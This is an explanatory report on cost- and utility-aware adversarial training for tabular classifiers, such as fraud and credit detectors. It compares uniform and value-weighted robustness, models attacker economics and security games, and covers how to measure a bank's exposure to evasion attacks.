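# Adversarial training when some attacks are worth more than others

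## How adversarial training works and what it treats as equal

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A model trained only on unaltered data can fail badly when someone deliberately alters an input, so the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mostly on images, but fraud and abuse raise the same problem. A fraudster edits a payment, a borrower edits a loan application, or the owner of a bot account buys likes for it, to get past a model that would otherwise have caught them. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) studied these three cases in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* and pointed out that the attacks differ enormously in how much they earn, a difference that standard adversarial training does not take into account.

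The models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input x, such as a photograph or the columns of a payment record, and return a label, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". A classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts them using the loss ℓ, which measures how wrong the model is on an example whose true label y is known. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction.

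An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The change can be very small, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason. Suppose a model scores an input by a weighted sum of its n numbers, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every number by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε × m × n. This total grows with n, and an image has thousands of numbers, so even a small ε can move the score a lot. They argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It fooled one of their networks for handwritten digits 89.4% of the time. When they trained the same kind of network on an even mix of clean and attacked digits, the attack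 succeeded 17.9% of the time.

### The standard objective

The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of n examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and δ is the change the attacker adds to the input x. The double bars denote the size of that change, which for images is usually the largest change to any one pixel. The attack budget ε caps this size. The inner "max" represents an attacker who picks the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The sum and the 1/n average these worst-case losses over the training set. The outer "min" represents the developer, who looks for the parameters that make this average as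 low as possible.

If the developer could reduce this quantity almost to zero, no change within the budget would fool the model on those examples. The objective provides no guarantee against larger changes.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small move:

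$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big)$$

Here α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection that returns the input to the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

Their recipe for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8, and an attack of seven steps of size 2. The program draws a batch of photographs and starts each one from a random point inside its budget. At each step, it works out which way each pixel should move to raise the loss and moves it by 2. These moves could take a pixel more than 8 away from its original value, so the projection pulls any such pixel back to a difference of 8. After the seventh step, the program updates the parameters as usual, but computes the loss on the attacked photographs. When the same photograph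 comes round again, the program attacks it afresh, because the model has changed and the old attack may no longer work.

One worry is that PGD might miss the worst change, so that the model trains against a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points on each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence about attacks that use gradients, though it can't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to. Another worry is that an update against one attack might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, rules this out for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the evidence here is experimental. The loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

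The strength of the attack simulated in training greatly affects how robust the network becomes. Networks trained on the one-step fast gradient sign attack with a large perturbation budget learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against PGD.

### Weight, budget and wrong labels

The objective gives every example the same loss weight, 1/n, so a fraudulent payment of 15 dollars counts as much as one of 15,000. An example with a high loss still affects the parameters more than one the model already handles well, but the formula doesn't tie that effect to what is at stake.

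The attack budget ε is also the same for every example, so the simulated attacker can change the input for the small payment as much as the input for the large one.

Adversarial training also treats all wrong labels as equal, because the inner maximum only raises the loss on the true label, regardless of which wrong label results. Zhang and Evans (2018) objected to this in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* because, in security, mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one does more damage than the reverse. The imbalance is greater in fraud detection, where hardly anyone would want to get an honest payment flagged, yet the standard objective attacks honest payments along with fraudulent ones. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) had already avoided this in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* by attacking only the malicious examples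 when they retrained a model.

A developer can change each of these settings independently. A larger loss weight makes the error caused by an attack count more in training, without changing the attack. With a larger budget, the model trains on a harder attack. Treating wrong labels differently changes which mistakes training discourages.

### Why the model cannot resist everything

Loss weights can matter in adversarial training because real models are far from reaching zero worst-case loss on every example. If some set of parameters did reach it, those parameters would be best under any positive weights, since zero is the lowest value each example's loss can take.

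*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the usual budget of 8 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, so the attacks make it misclassify about one in five of the images it had right. That model is a very large network. An ordinary ResNet-18, which is much smaller, reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack with the fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, on a weaker test.

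Hardening also lowers clean accuracy. The 2017 network scored 87.3% on clean photographs, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Bunzel measured this loss across four benchmarks. Against the best unhardened model on each, the average gap ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, but this comparison is unfair to adversarial training because the best models often use stronger designs. Against unhardened models of the same or a closely related design, the gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points, and with exact matches only, it was 4.0 to 14.0. The last range is probably the best estimate of the loss caused by the training itself, though just under half of the models had an exact match.

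Kireev and colleagues explain the loss in terms of features, the columns or measurements that make up an input. Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to features the attacker can alter, but these features often carry useful information, which the model can then no longer fully use. The model's capacity also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some returned the same class for every input, although the same networks could learn the task from clean data.

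So some attacks will get through, and the developer's settings affect which ones, even if the developer leaves every weight at 1/n and every budget at ε.

### Cost, gain and utility

An attack's worth is easiest to see on a single payment. Using a public dataset of about 600,000 card transactions, Kireev and colleagues assumed that a fraudster could change three things, and they set a price for each. Faking a different type of device costs 10 cents, using a new email domain costs 20 cents, and using a different type of payment card costs about 20 dollars, roughly the price of a card on darknet markets in the United States at the time.

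Suppose the detector flags a fraudulent payment of 200 dollars, but the payment would pass with all three changes. The evasion cost is what the attacker must spend to get the input past the model, here 20.30 dollars. The gain is what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds, here 200 dollars. Utility is gain minus evasion cost, here 179.70 dollars. The profit margin τ is the minimum utility the attacker requires to go ahead. A fraudster would attempt this payment with a margin of 50 dollars but not with a margin of 190.

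Kireev and colleagues build two model attackers from these quantities. The cost-bounded adversary has the same spending limit for every example, whatever it is worth. With a limit of ten dollars this fraudster will fake devices and email domains but never buy a card, whether the payment is for 15 dollars or 2,000. It is the attacker of the standard objective, with spending in place of distance. The utility-bounded adversary spends on an example as long as the utility does not fall below the margin:

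$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ \ge\ \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x')\ \le\ g(x)-\tau$$

where g is the gain and c the evasion cost of turning x into x′. With a margin of ten dollars, this fraudster will spend up to 5 dollars on the 15-dollar payment and up to 1,990 on the 2,000-dollar one. The rearrangement on the right only yields a fixed budget for each payment if the gain stays put while the attacker edits the record, which Kireev and colleagues assume for most of their work. Neither adversary looks for the most profitable attack, either. Any input that gets past the model within the limit will do.

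Papers in this literature use the word "cost" for different things. Kireev and colleagues use it for the money an attacker spends. Zhang and Evans use it for the harm to whoever runs the model, which they set out in a cost matrix, a table with one entry for each kind of misclassification. Goodfellow and colleagues use it for the training loss. A defender wants the attacker's spending to be high and the harm to be low, so two papers on "cost-sensitive" robustness may have very little to do with each other.

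### Attackers who counted the cost before 2014

Models of attackers who weigh cost against reward predate the standard objective. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on learning systems to work on spam filters in 2004, a decade before image classifiers drew wide attention to the subject. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email's features has a cost. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if their total cost is less than the utility of fooling the filter. The filter has a separate table of costs for its mistakes. The game already includes most of the concepts used today, but the spammer's reward depends only on the true label and the label the filter assigns. Every spam message that gets through is therefore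 worth the same, and the spammer has the same spending limit for each. Later work would call this a cost-bounded adversary.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter and instead had the attacker probe it with test messages. They started from the email the spammer would most like to send and added up a penalty for each change to it, with a larger penalty for deleting the product's name than for deleting most other words. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest total penalty of any message that passes the filter. The penalty includes lost reward. In one of their examples, a card fraudster forgoes certain purchases, which makes detection less likely but also brings in less money.

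Once images became the main subject, the early approach was "largely abandoned", as Kireev and colleagues put it, in favour of limits on distance. That made sense for photographs, because all pixels come in the same unit and a small distance roughly corresponds to a change nobody would notice. Some cost models survived. In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker still weighs looking harmless against the cost of the changes, and leaves the input alone if no evasion is worth it. Small-change rules also drew criticism from within the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that the security case for them was much weaker than the case for other possible rules, and called for realistic threat models.

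It is hard to define a small change to a payment record. For example, there is no sensible distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but passing one off as the other has a price, which Kireev and colleagues put at ten cents.

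## Why equal protection fails when attacks differ in value

Suppose a developer trains a fraud detector against an attacker who can spend up to $60 on any payment, and no attack within that budget gets past it. A fraudster with a $50 payment gives up, because even a successful attack would lose money. A fraudster with a $2,000 payment spends $61 and keeps the rest. The detector therefore protects only the smallest payments, which were hardly worth stealing.

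### The attacker's profit and the defender's loss

A short derivation shows how general this is. It is original to this report but uses the definitions of gain and evasion cost from Kireev and colleagues.

Take a set of fraudulent payments that the detector would flag if nobody edited them. For payment i, let g_i be the gain, and let c_i be the evasion cost of the cheapest edit that gets the payment past the model. Assume that the attacker knows both numbers, can make any number of attacks, and has a profit margin of zero. Attacking payment i then earns g_i − c_i, and the attacker leaves the payment alone unless that is positive. The total profit is:

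$$P=\sum_i \max(g_i-c_i,\,0)$$

The defender's loss is a different sum. A bank that has to refund a $2,000 payment is out $2,000, whatever the attacker spent along the way:

$$L=\sum_{i:\ c_i<g_i} g_i$$

The difference between L and P is the attacker's total spending on evasion. That money goes to whoever sells the cards and email domains, and the defender doesn't recover it.

Suppose the developer raises c_i on a $2,000 payment from $100 to $1,900. The attacker's profit drops from $1,900 to $100, but the attacker still goes ahead and the defender still loses $2,000. The loss doesn't change until c_i reaches g_i, when it falls to zero, and raising c_i further adds nothing. With a positive profit margin τ, the drop comes slightly earlier, once c_i exceeds g_i − τ.

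If uniform training with a budget of ε succeeds, it raises every evasion cost to just above ε, and the remaining loss is the sum of all gains above that level. Raising ε protects the least valuable payments first and the most valuable last.

The step is somewhat less sharp for real attackers, because fraudsters pay different prices and rarely know c_i exactly. A cost of $1,900 would therefore put some of them off. Set-up costs are a more serious complication. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that an attacker's costs must include finding victims and turning access into money, as well as the break-in itself. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, modelled attackers who face a large initial cost for each new exploit. Their model predicted that mass attackers would be slow to develop new exploits and would mostly use one vulnerability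 per software version, and data on two million attack signatures supported this. A fraudster with a large set-up cost stays away if the total profit P doesn't cover it. Halfway protection lowers P, so it can keep such a fraudster out of the business altogether, even though it saves no payment from one who is already in it.

### Three detectors compared

In an invented example, 1,000 fraudulent payments, 900 of $50 and 100 of $2,000, total $245,000. The mixture resembles real fraud. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud across Europe consists largely of many small transactions, while fraudulent credit transfers are rarer but cost more per case in most countries. According to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*,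 credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, and cards for €1.3 billion.

Evading Detector A costs $61 on every payment, which is roughly the goal of uniform training with a $60 budget. Evading Detector B costs $21 on a small payment and $1,001 on a large one. Evading Detector C costs $1 on a small payment and $2,001 on a large one.

| Detector | Cost to evade, $50 payment | Cost to evade, $2,000 payment | Payments worth attacking | Attacker's profit | Defender's loss |
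|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $61 | $61 | 10% | $193,900 | $200,000 |
| B | $21 | $1,001 | 100% | $126,000 | $245,000 |
| C | $1 | $2,001 | 90% | $44,100 | $45,000 |

Detector A has by far the lowest attack success rate. It would look even better in a test that gave every attack the same $60 limit, where no attacks would succeed against A and 90% would succeed against B and C. But C loses the least money, and A loses more than four times as much as C.

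Evading Detector B costs the attacker $119,000, nearly half of the takings, but the defender still loses everything. B would beat A only if the fraudster had a set-up cost between $126,000 and $193,900, which would make B unprofitable to attack while leaving A profitable.

The average profit per successful attack can mislead too. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues proposed this measure, which they call average utility, for attackers who care about profit. It is $1,939 for A, $126 for B and $49 for C, so B looks far better than A even though B costs the defender $45,000 more. With no protection, the average is $245. Detector A raises it about eightfold while lowering both the attacker's total profit and the defender's loss, because the small payments drop out of the average.

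This comparison assumes that a model can achieve each of these profiles. At the prices Kireev and colleagues set for card fraud, evasion could never cost close to $1,001, because all three possible edits together cost $20.30. If a payment still fails after those edits, spending more won't get it through. Detector C also costs much more to evade on average than A, at $201 per payment against $61, and training might not be able to achieve that.

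Much of C's advantage comes from this extra strength. If the developer had to keep A's total evasion cost of $61,000 and could only move it between payments, the best allocation would fully protect 30 large payments and 20 small ones. The defender would then lose $184,000, only 8% less than with A. So if robustness were a fixed sum of dollars, shifting it towards valuable payments would help much less than the table suggests, at least against an attacker who can make unlimited attacks.

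But we have no particular reason to expect a fixed sum. A detector could ignore device, email domain and card type on large payments and use them on small ones. Editing those features would then be useless on large payments, and only large payments would lose accuracy. C stands for this sort of model.

### An attacker with a limited number of attacks

Most fraudsters can't attack everything. Suppose this one has the time or the stolen accounts for only 100 attacks and picks the most profitable. Against detector A, the fraudster still makes $193,900 and the defender still loses $200,000, because only the 100 large payments were worth attacking. Against detector C, the fraudster attacks 100 of the small payments and makes $4,900, while the defender loses $5,000, so the defender now loses 40 times as much with A as with C.

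Redistributing protection also helps more against this attacker. If the 30 large and 20 small payments were protected with the same total evasion cost as in A, the fraudster would take the other 70 large payments and 30 small ones. The loss would be $141,500, 29% less than with A.

When an attacker can make only a limited number of attacks, they choose the most profitable payments, so extra protection on some payments can do harm by pushing them toward larger ones. Suppose a fraudster can make 100 attacks, and evading a detector costs $1 on small payments and $1,960 on large ones. A small payment yields a profit of $49 and a large one $40, so the fraudster attacks small ones and the defender loses $5,000. Raising the evasion cost of small payments to $15 cuts the profit on each to $35. The fraudster then switches to large payments, and the defender loses $200,000, even though the fraudster's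 total profit falls from $4,900 to $4,000.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) described the same effect in defence against terrorism. In its model, a defender divides resources between sites, and an attacker who can see the division strikes one of them. Protecting a site makes an attack on the others more likely, so any site can become "too secure", meaning that the defender would do better to throw resources away than to spend more on it. Spending too much on sites of low value wastes money and pushes the attacker towards the valuable ones. The best plan often leaves some sites unprotected.

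Bier gives a real-world example that resembles uniform training. The US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the federal money for terrorism preparedness, and about 40% of the total was split equally among states regardless of size, risk or need. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county's equipment "could have gone to Seattle where the real threat is".

### What security games even out

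Researchers have worked out in some detail how best to divide protection in security games, which model guards and attackers. The defender commits to a random schedule of guards, and the attacker observes it and then chooses one target. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) addresses problems such as placing air marshals on US flights. US airlines were flying 27,000 domestic flights a day, far too many to cover, and the paper notes that flights need not all carry equal weight in the schedule.

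A small case shows how the solution works. There are two targets, worth $2,000 and $50 to the attacker, and one guard. An attack on a guarded target earns nothing. If the guard spends half the time at each, an attack on the large target earns $1,000 on average and an attack on the small one $25, so the attacker goes for the large one. The defender should keep moving guard time to the large target until both are equally attractive. If v is a target's value and x is the average payoff the defender wants to leave the attacker, the share of time the guard must spend there is:

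$$q = 1-\frac{x}{v}$$

The two shares must add up to one, so x is about $48.78. The guard spends 97.6% of the time at the large target and 2.4% at the small one. This unequal coverage cuts the attacker's best payoff from $1,000 to less than $49.

The paper's algorithm, ORIGAMI, does this for thousands of targets. It starts with the most attractive target and adds others in order of their value to the attacker. Each time, it raises the coverage of the targets already on the list so that they all stay equally attractive. It stops when the guards run out, or when one target is guarded all the time and the attacker's payoff from it can't fall any further. Targets that never make the list get no coverage, because the attacker already prefers other targets and guarding them would change nothing.

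This also holds when one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, the case Powell (2009) studied in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*. The defender still does best by keeping the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. When several sites are equally good for the attacker, it strikes the one that hurts the defender least.

For a fraud detector, evening out the payoff means setting c_i to g_i − x for every payment worth more than x and leaving the rest unprotected. The utility-bounded adversary's spending limit has the same form, with the profit margin in place of x.

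The comparison is limited because the attacker in these games strikes once, whereas a fraudster with no limit on attacks takes every profitable payment. In the example, evasion costs of $1 and $1,951 would leave a profit of $49 on every payment, and the unlimited fraudster would take all $245,000. For a fraudster with 100 attacks, the same costs make small and large payments equally attractive, and adding another dollar to the cost for large payments would make the small ones the better choice. (Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that ties go in the defender's favor because a tiny adjustment can often ensure this.) Against an unlimited attacker, the defender needs to reduce the profit on the most valuable payments to zero, as detector C does.

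Protection is also harder to reallocate in a model than in a guard schedule. Moving an hour of guard time from one target to another doesn't affect a third, but a model processes every payment with the same parameters. Training that makes it harder for one payment to evade detection can therefore change how hard it is for any other.

### When equal protection is good enough

Uniform training works well if the gains are similar. If every payment is worth between $180 and $220, a single budget of $220 protects them all and exceeds what any of them needs by at most $40. Gains are usually similar in image research. For example, two photographs of pandas, the example in the slides by Kireev and colleagues, are worth the same to an attacker. A company that runs separate detectors for small card purchases and large transfers may also find that the gains within each group are similar enough for uniform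 training.

A uniform budget also works if it is above every gain. In the three-detector example, a uniform budget of $2,000 would stop all the fraud, provided the training succeeded. But the model must then resist $2,000 of editing on a $50 payment, which can greatly reduce accuracy for no benefit. How much this matters depends on what the attacker can buy. On the card data with the $20.30 ceiling, any budget above that figure allows every possible edit. For payments well above $20, a generous uniform budget is therefore practically the same as one based on value.

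Equal protection can work as well as uneven protection against an attacker who can't choose targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft Research report, argues that someone who attacks en masse has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If the fraudster in the example had to pay for evasion before learning what a payment was worth, only the averages would matter. The average gain is $245, so a uniform evasion cost of $246 would deter this fraudster as well as uneven costs with the same average.

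Telling good targets from bad ones can be very hard. Herley calculated that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. This may be getting easier. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attackers have tended to go either for scale or for a few very profitable targets because developing an exploit is expensive and adapting it to each victim would take enormous sophistication, and argues that language models are changing these economics. In payment fraud, attackers have rarely had trouble telling which targets are valuable, since they can read the amount.

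In the last case, the defender can't estimate the attacker's gains. Kireev and colleagues list this as part of the main limitation of their method, which requires an estimate of how much the attacker values each success. For bot accounts they used the number of followers, a crude measure of an account's value. In other settings, the attacker may want something the defender wouldn't think to measure. Bier mentions the Statue of Liberty, which might attract terrorists far more than the lives and money at risk there would suggest.

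Equal budgets are right only if the gains happen to be equal, so they aren't a neutral choice. The defender doesn't need exact figures, because a rough upper limit on each gain is enough for safety. Overestimating a gain wastes some robustness, whereas underestimating it can leave the example open to attack. If the defender can't say which examples are worth more than others, uniform training is a sensible default. A bank is rarely in that position, since it already knows that a $2,000 payment is worth more to a thief than a $50 one.

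## Estimating what attacks cost and earn, and measuring exposure

A bank knows the amount of every payment, but not what a fraudster would have to spend to get it past the detector. To estimate that, the bank needs the cost of each change the fraudster can make and a way to search for the cheapest set of changes that works. It can then work out how much money its current detector leaves open to attack before deciding whether to retrain it.

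### Building a price list

The list starts with the features an attacker can change. A borrower can misstate an income but can't edit a credit bureau's records. Researchers often restrict their attacks to changeable features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 kept unchangeable features fixed. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), for example, attacked models of peer-to-peer loans only through features the applicant controls. Far fewer studies put a price on the changes. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier works on attacking tabular models, and only the one by Kireev and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in money.

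Their list for card payments has only the three prices given earlier. A device type costs 10 cents because software can easily fake it, and an email domain costs 20 cents because fraudsters usually can't automate the registration.

The list for home loans is much longer, because the applicant can change 28 of the 33 features.

| What the applicant changes | Price |
|---|---|
| Weekday or hour of the application, type of contract | $0.10 each |
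| Stated income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Phone details | $10 each |
| Car or home ownership, occupation, type of housing | $100 each |
| Education, family status, children | $1,000 each |
| Credit score from an outside agency | $10,000 per step |

A SIM card is priced at $10. Changes that the applicant can reverse, such as signing a car over to someone for the duration of the application, are priced at $100. Forgery, such as a fake university diploma, and permanent changes of status are priced at $1,000. The attacker's total is the sum of the prices, so an applicant who adds $5,000 to their income, borrows a car and gets a new phone number spends $5,110.

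Credit scores need a formula, because the same increase costs more near the top of the scale. Kireev and colleagues based theirs on credit piggybacking, in which someone with good credit shares an account with a buyer for a fee. They assumed that the seller has the maximum score of 1 and that the buyer ends up with the average of the two scores. Each purchase therefore halves the buyer's distance from 1. Raising a score from x to x′ costs:

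$$c(x,x')=C\,\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

where C is the price of one purchase, here $10,000. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one purchase, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Going all the way from 0.5 to 0.95 costs about $33,000, and no amount of money buys a perfect score. Kireev and colleagues don't present this as fully realistic, since nobody outside the agencies knows exactly how they compute a score.

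Adding up prices assumes that each change costs the same whatever else the attacker buys. This assumption can fail if sellers bundle items, such as a stolen identity with a phone number, an address and a credit history. It also fails if the attacker can reuse a purchase. A $20 card that works for ten payments costs the fraudster $2 per payment.

### Which errors are safe

Defenders seldom know these prices exactly, but a lower bound on each is enough. If no listed price is higher than what the attacker really pays, any set of changes the attacker can afford also fits the budget at the listed prices. A model that resists everything within the budget at the listed prices therefore resists everything the attacker can afford. For gains, it is safer to guess too high.

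The bound has to hold for every feature, and leaving a changeable feature off the list amounts to giving it an infinite price. The home-loan list probably violates the bound for income. A forged payslip should cost about the same whether it shows $3,000 or $6,000, so a price of one dollar per extra dollar of income may be far too high. Kireev and colleagues included that price to show that their method can handle numerical features. A lender who copied the price could badly underestimate its exposure.

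Assuming that edits cost the attacker almost nothing would be safe but useless. Nearly every payment that some edit could get through would count as exposed, and training against an attacker who can afford almost any edit would reduce accuracy without any benefit.

Kireev and colleagues used the amount of the payment or the loan as the attacker's gain. Both are reasonable upper limits. A fraudster who buys a $1,000 phone with a stolen card will probably resell it for less, and a borrower who intends to default may make a few repayments first. The follower counts they used for bot accounts are harder to defend, because costs are in dollars and subtracting them from a number of followers values each follower at one dollar.

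The risk of getting caught lowers an attacker's expected gain. If a failed attempt has a 5% chance of costing the fraudster an account worth $400, the defender could subtract $20 from the estimated gain, though a cautious defender would not.

A fraudster may also be able to change the transaction amount. Kireev and colleagues tested this on the payment data by letting the attacker raise the amount at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. The results against undefended models hardly changed. At that cost, raising the amount brings no extra profit, although it could still help if it makes the detector less likely to flag the transaction.

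### Searching for a cheap attack

For each fraudulent payment the detector flags, the defender now needs to find the cheapest edit that gets it through. Kireev and colleagues treat this as a search through a graph. Each node is a record the attacker could submit. An edge joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the price of that change. For a numerical feature, the search tries only values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but can miss a cheaper attack between two grid values.

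Their algorithm, Universal Greedy, starts at the original record and looks at every record one change away. It moves to the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{s(t)-s(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where v is the current record, t is the candidate, s is the model's score for "legitimate" and c is the price of the change. In other words, it makes the change that raises the score most per dollar. It then repeats this from the new record until the detector lets the record through or the attacker can't afford another change. The search needs only the detector's scores, so it also works on models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

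Suppose a detector gives a $200 fraudulent payment a score of 0.20 and passes anything above 0.50. A new email domain would add 0.10 for 20 cents, or 0.50 per dollar. A different device would add 0.04 for 10 cents, or 0.40 per dollar. A different card would add 0.35 for $20, which is less than 0.02 per dollar. The search changes the email domain and then the device, bringing the score to 0.34 if the effects simply add up. That is still below 0.50, so the search also changes the card, for a total cost of $20.30. Changing only the card would have brought the score to 0.55 for $20.

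Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search, which examines records in order of increasing cost and so always finds the cheapest attack. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times as much as the cheapest ones on average. Across all three kinds of model they tested, the average ratio was 1.80 and the median was 1, so the greedy search usually found the cheapest attack or one very close to it in cost.

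Some attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum needed. At the prices for card payments, this can only mean the search selected a card purchase when a change costing 10 or 20 cents would have been enough. This could happen if, for example, faking the device first makes a new email domain less convincing.

In an audit, these outliers make a payment that costs almost nothing to get through look like one that costs $20. Price estimates that are too low overstate the exposure, and a search that misses the cheapest attack understates it, but the defender can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

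With only three changeable features, the defender can avoid the problem by trying every combination. Three device types, 60 email domains and five card types would give 900 combinations per payment. For the home loans, 28 features with two values each would give 268 million, so a greedy search is the practical choice. Making the search less greedy by keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step, instead of one, didn't help much. When Kireev and colleagues tried this on card payments, the success rate changed by less than a percentage point at spending limits of $10 and $30, and the search took longer.

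### Measuring exposure

Kireev and colleagues summarise the attacks with three measures. Let N be the number of examples that the model classifies correctly before any attack, and S the set of successful attacks on them, with |S| members. Then:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{|S|}{N}\qquad \text{average cost}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}c_i\qquad \text{average utility}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-c_i)$$

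On the payment data, the attacker could turn nearly 100% of the test examples into successful attacks against an undefended TabNet, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression, a much simpler model, was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time even before any attack. On home loans, the average utility was between $400,000 and $600,000. The attacker spent at most $10,000 per application in these tests, so the profit was nearly the whole loan.

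The attackers in these tests had a fixed spending limit. An attacker with a $30 limit will buy a $20 card to get a $15 payment approved, which no real fraudster would do. To measure profit, the defender should set the spending limit for each payment to the amount the attacker would gain from it.

Average utility includes only successful attacks, so it can rise when a defence works, as it did with detector A. If attacks worth $10 and $1,000 succeed and the defender then blocks the $10 attack, the average rises from $505 to $1,000 while the attacker's total profit falls from $1,010 to $1,000.

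Multiplying the average utility by the success rate fixes this, because it gives the profit per correctly classified example. In the small example, this profit drops from $505 to $500. The same check is useful for published results. On home loans, Kireev and colleagues found that uniform training with a budget of $4,000 could raise the attacker's average utility. The increase might reflect a real failure of the defence, but blocking the smaller loans would also raise the average.

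None of the three measures counts fraud that the detector misses without any editing. That matters when comparing a hardened model with an ordinary one, since hardening usually lowers clean accuracy. If a hardened detector stops $30,000 of edited fraud but newly misses $40,000 of unedited fraud, the bank is $10,000 worse off, and the extra misses don't appear in the success rate or in either average. Adding the missed fraud to the earlier formula for the defender's loss gives:

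$$L=\sum_{i\ \text{missed}} g_i\;+\sum_{i\ \text{flagged},\ c_i<g_i} g_i$$

An audit should report this loss and the attacker's total profit alongside the three measures, using the same set of fraudulent payments for every model. It should also report how many honest payments each model flags, since a detector that blocks everything would reduce L to zero. Splitting the loss by payment size takes little extra work and shows whether the exposure comes from the few large payments or the many small ones.

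Few studies report the effects of attacks in money. All 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed, but only one measured how much money the bank lost. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) later reported that small changes to credit applications raised the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%. They also lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks bad loans above good ones, by about 10.6%. A lender can compare the rise in expected loss with the price of a defence, which is hard to do with the fall in AUC.

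### How much depends on the rules of the attack

All these figures depend on which edits the simulated attacker may make. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect by attacking the same models with the same budget under different rules for edits.

One of Zeng and colleagues' datasets consists of Lending Club loans, whose columns have to agree with one another. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month, for example, has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack designed for images might change the instalment to $340 and leave the other columns as they were, producing a record that a basic validity check would reject. When they ran such an attack and discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained, out of roughly 26,800 test loans. They then recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack to keep it consistent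 with the rest of the loan, and 2,071.0 valid attacks succeeded. When they also stopped the attacker from changing features that a borrower doesn't control, the number rose to 2,832.3.

The last restriction kept the attack away from columns where a change could break other rules, such as the rule that an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. It didn't make the attack stronger, although the attacker seemed to do better with fewer options. Before the restriction, only 73.2% of the successful attacks were valid, or about 2,830, which is almost the same number as afterwards.

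The figure of 3.7 mostly reflects how rarely an attack that ignores the rules produces a valid loan by accident, so we can learn very little about the model from it. The higher figure counts every prediction that changed, not just the profitable attacks. Some of those predictions may be for good loans that the attack pushed towards rejection, which no borrower would pay for.

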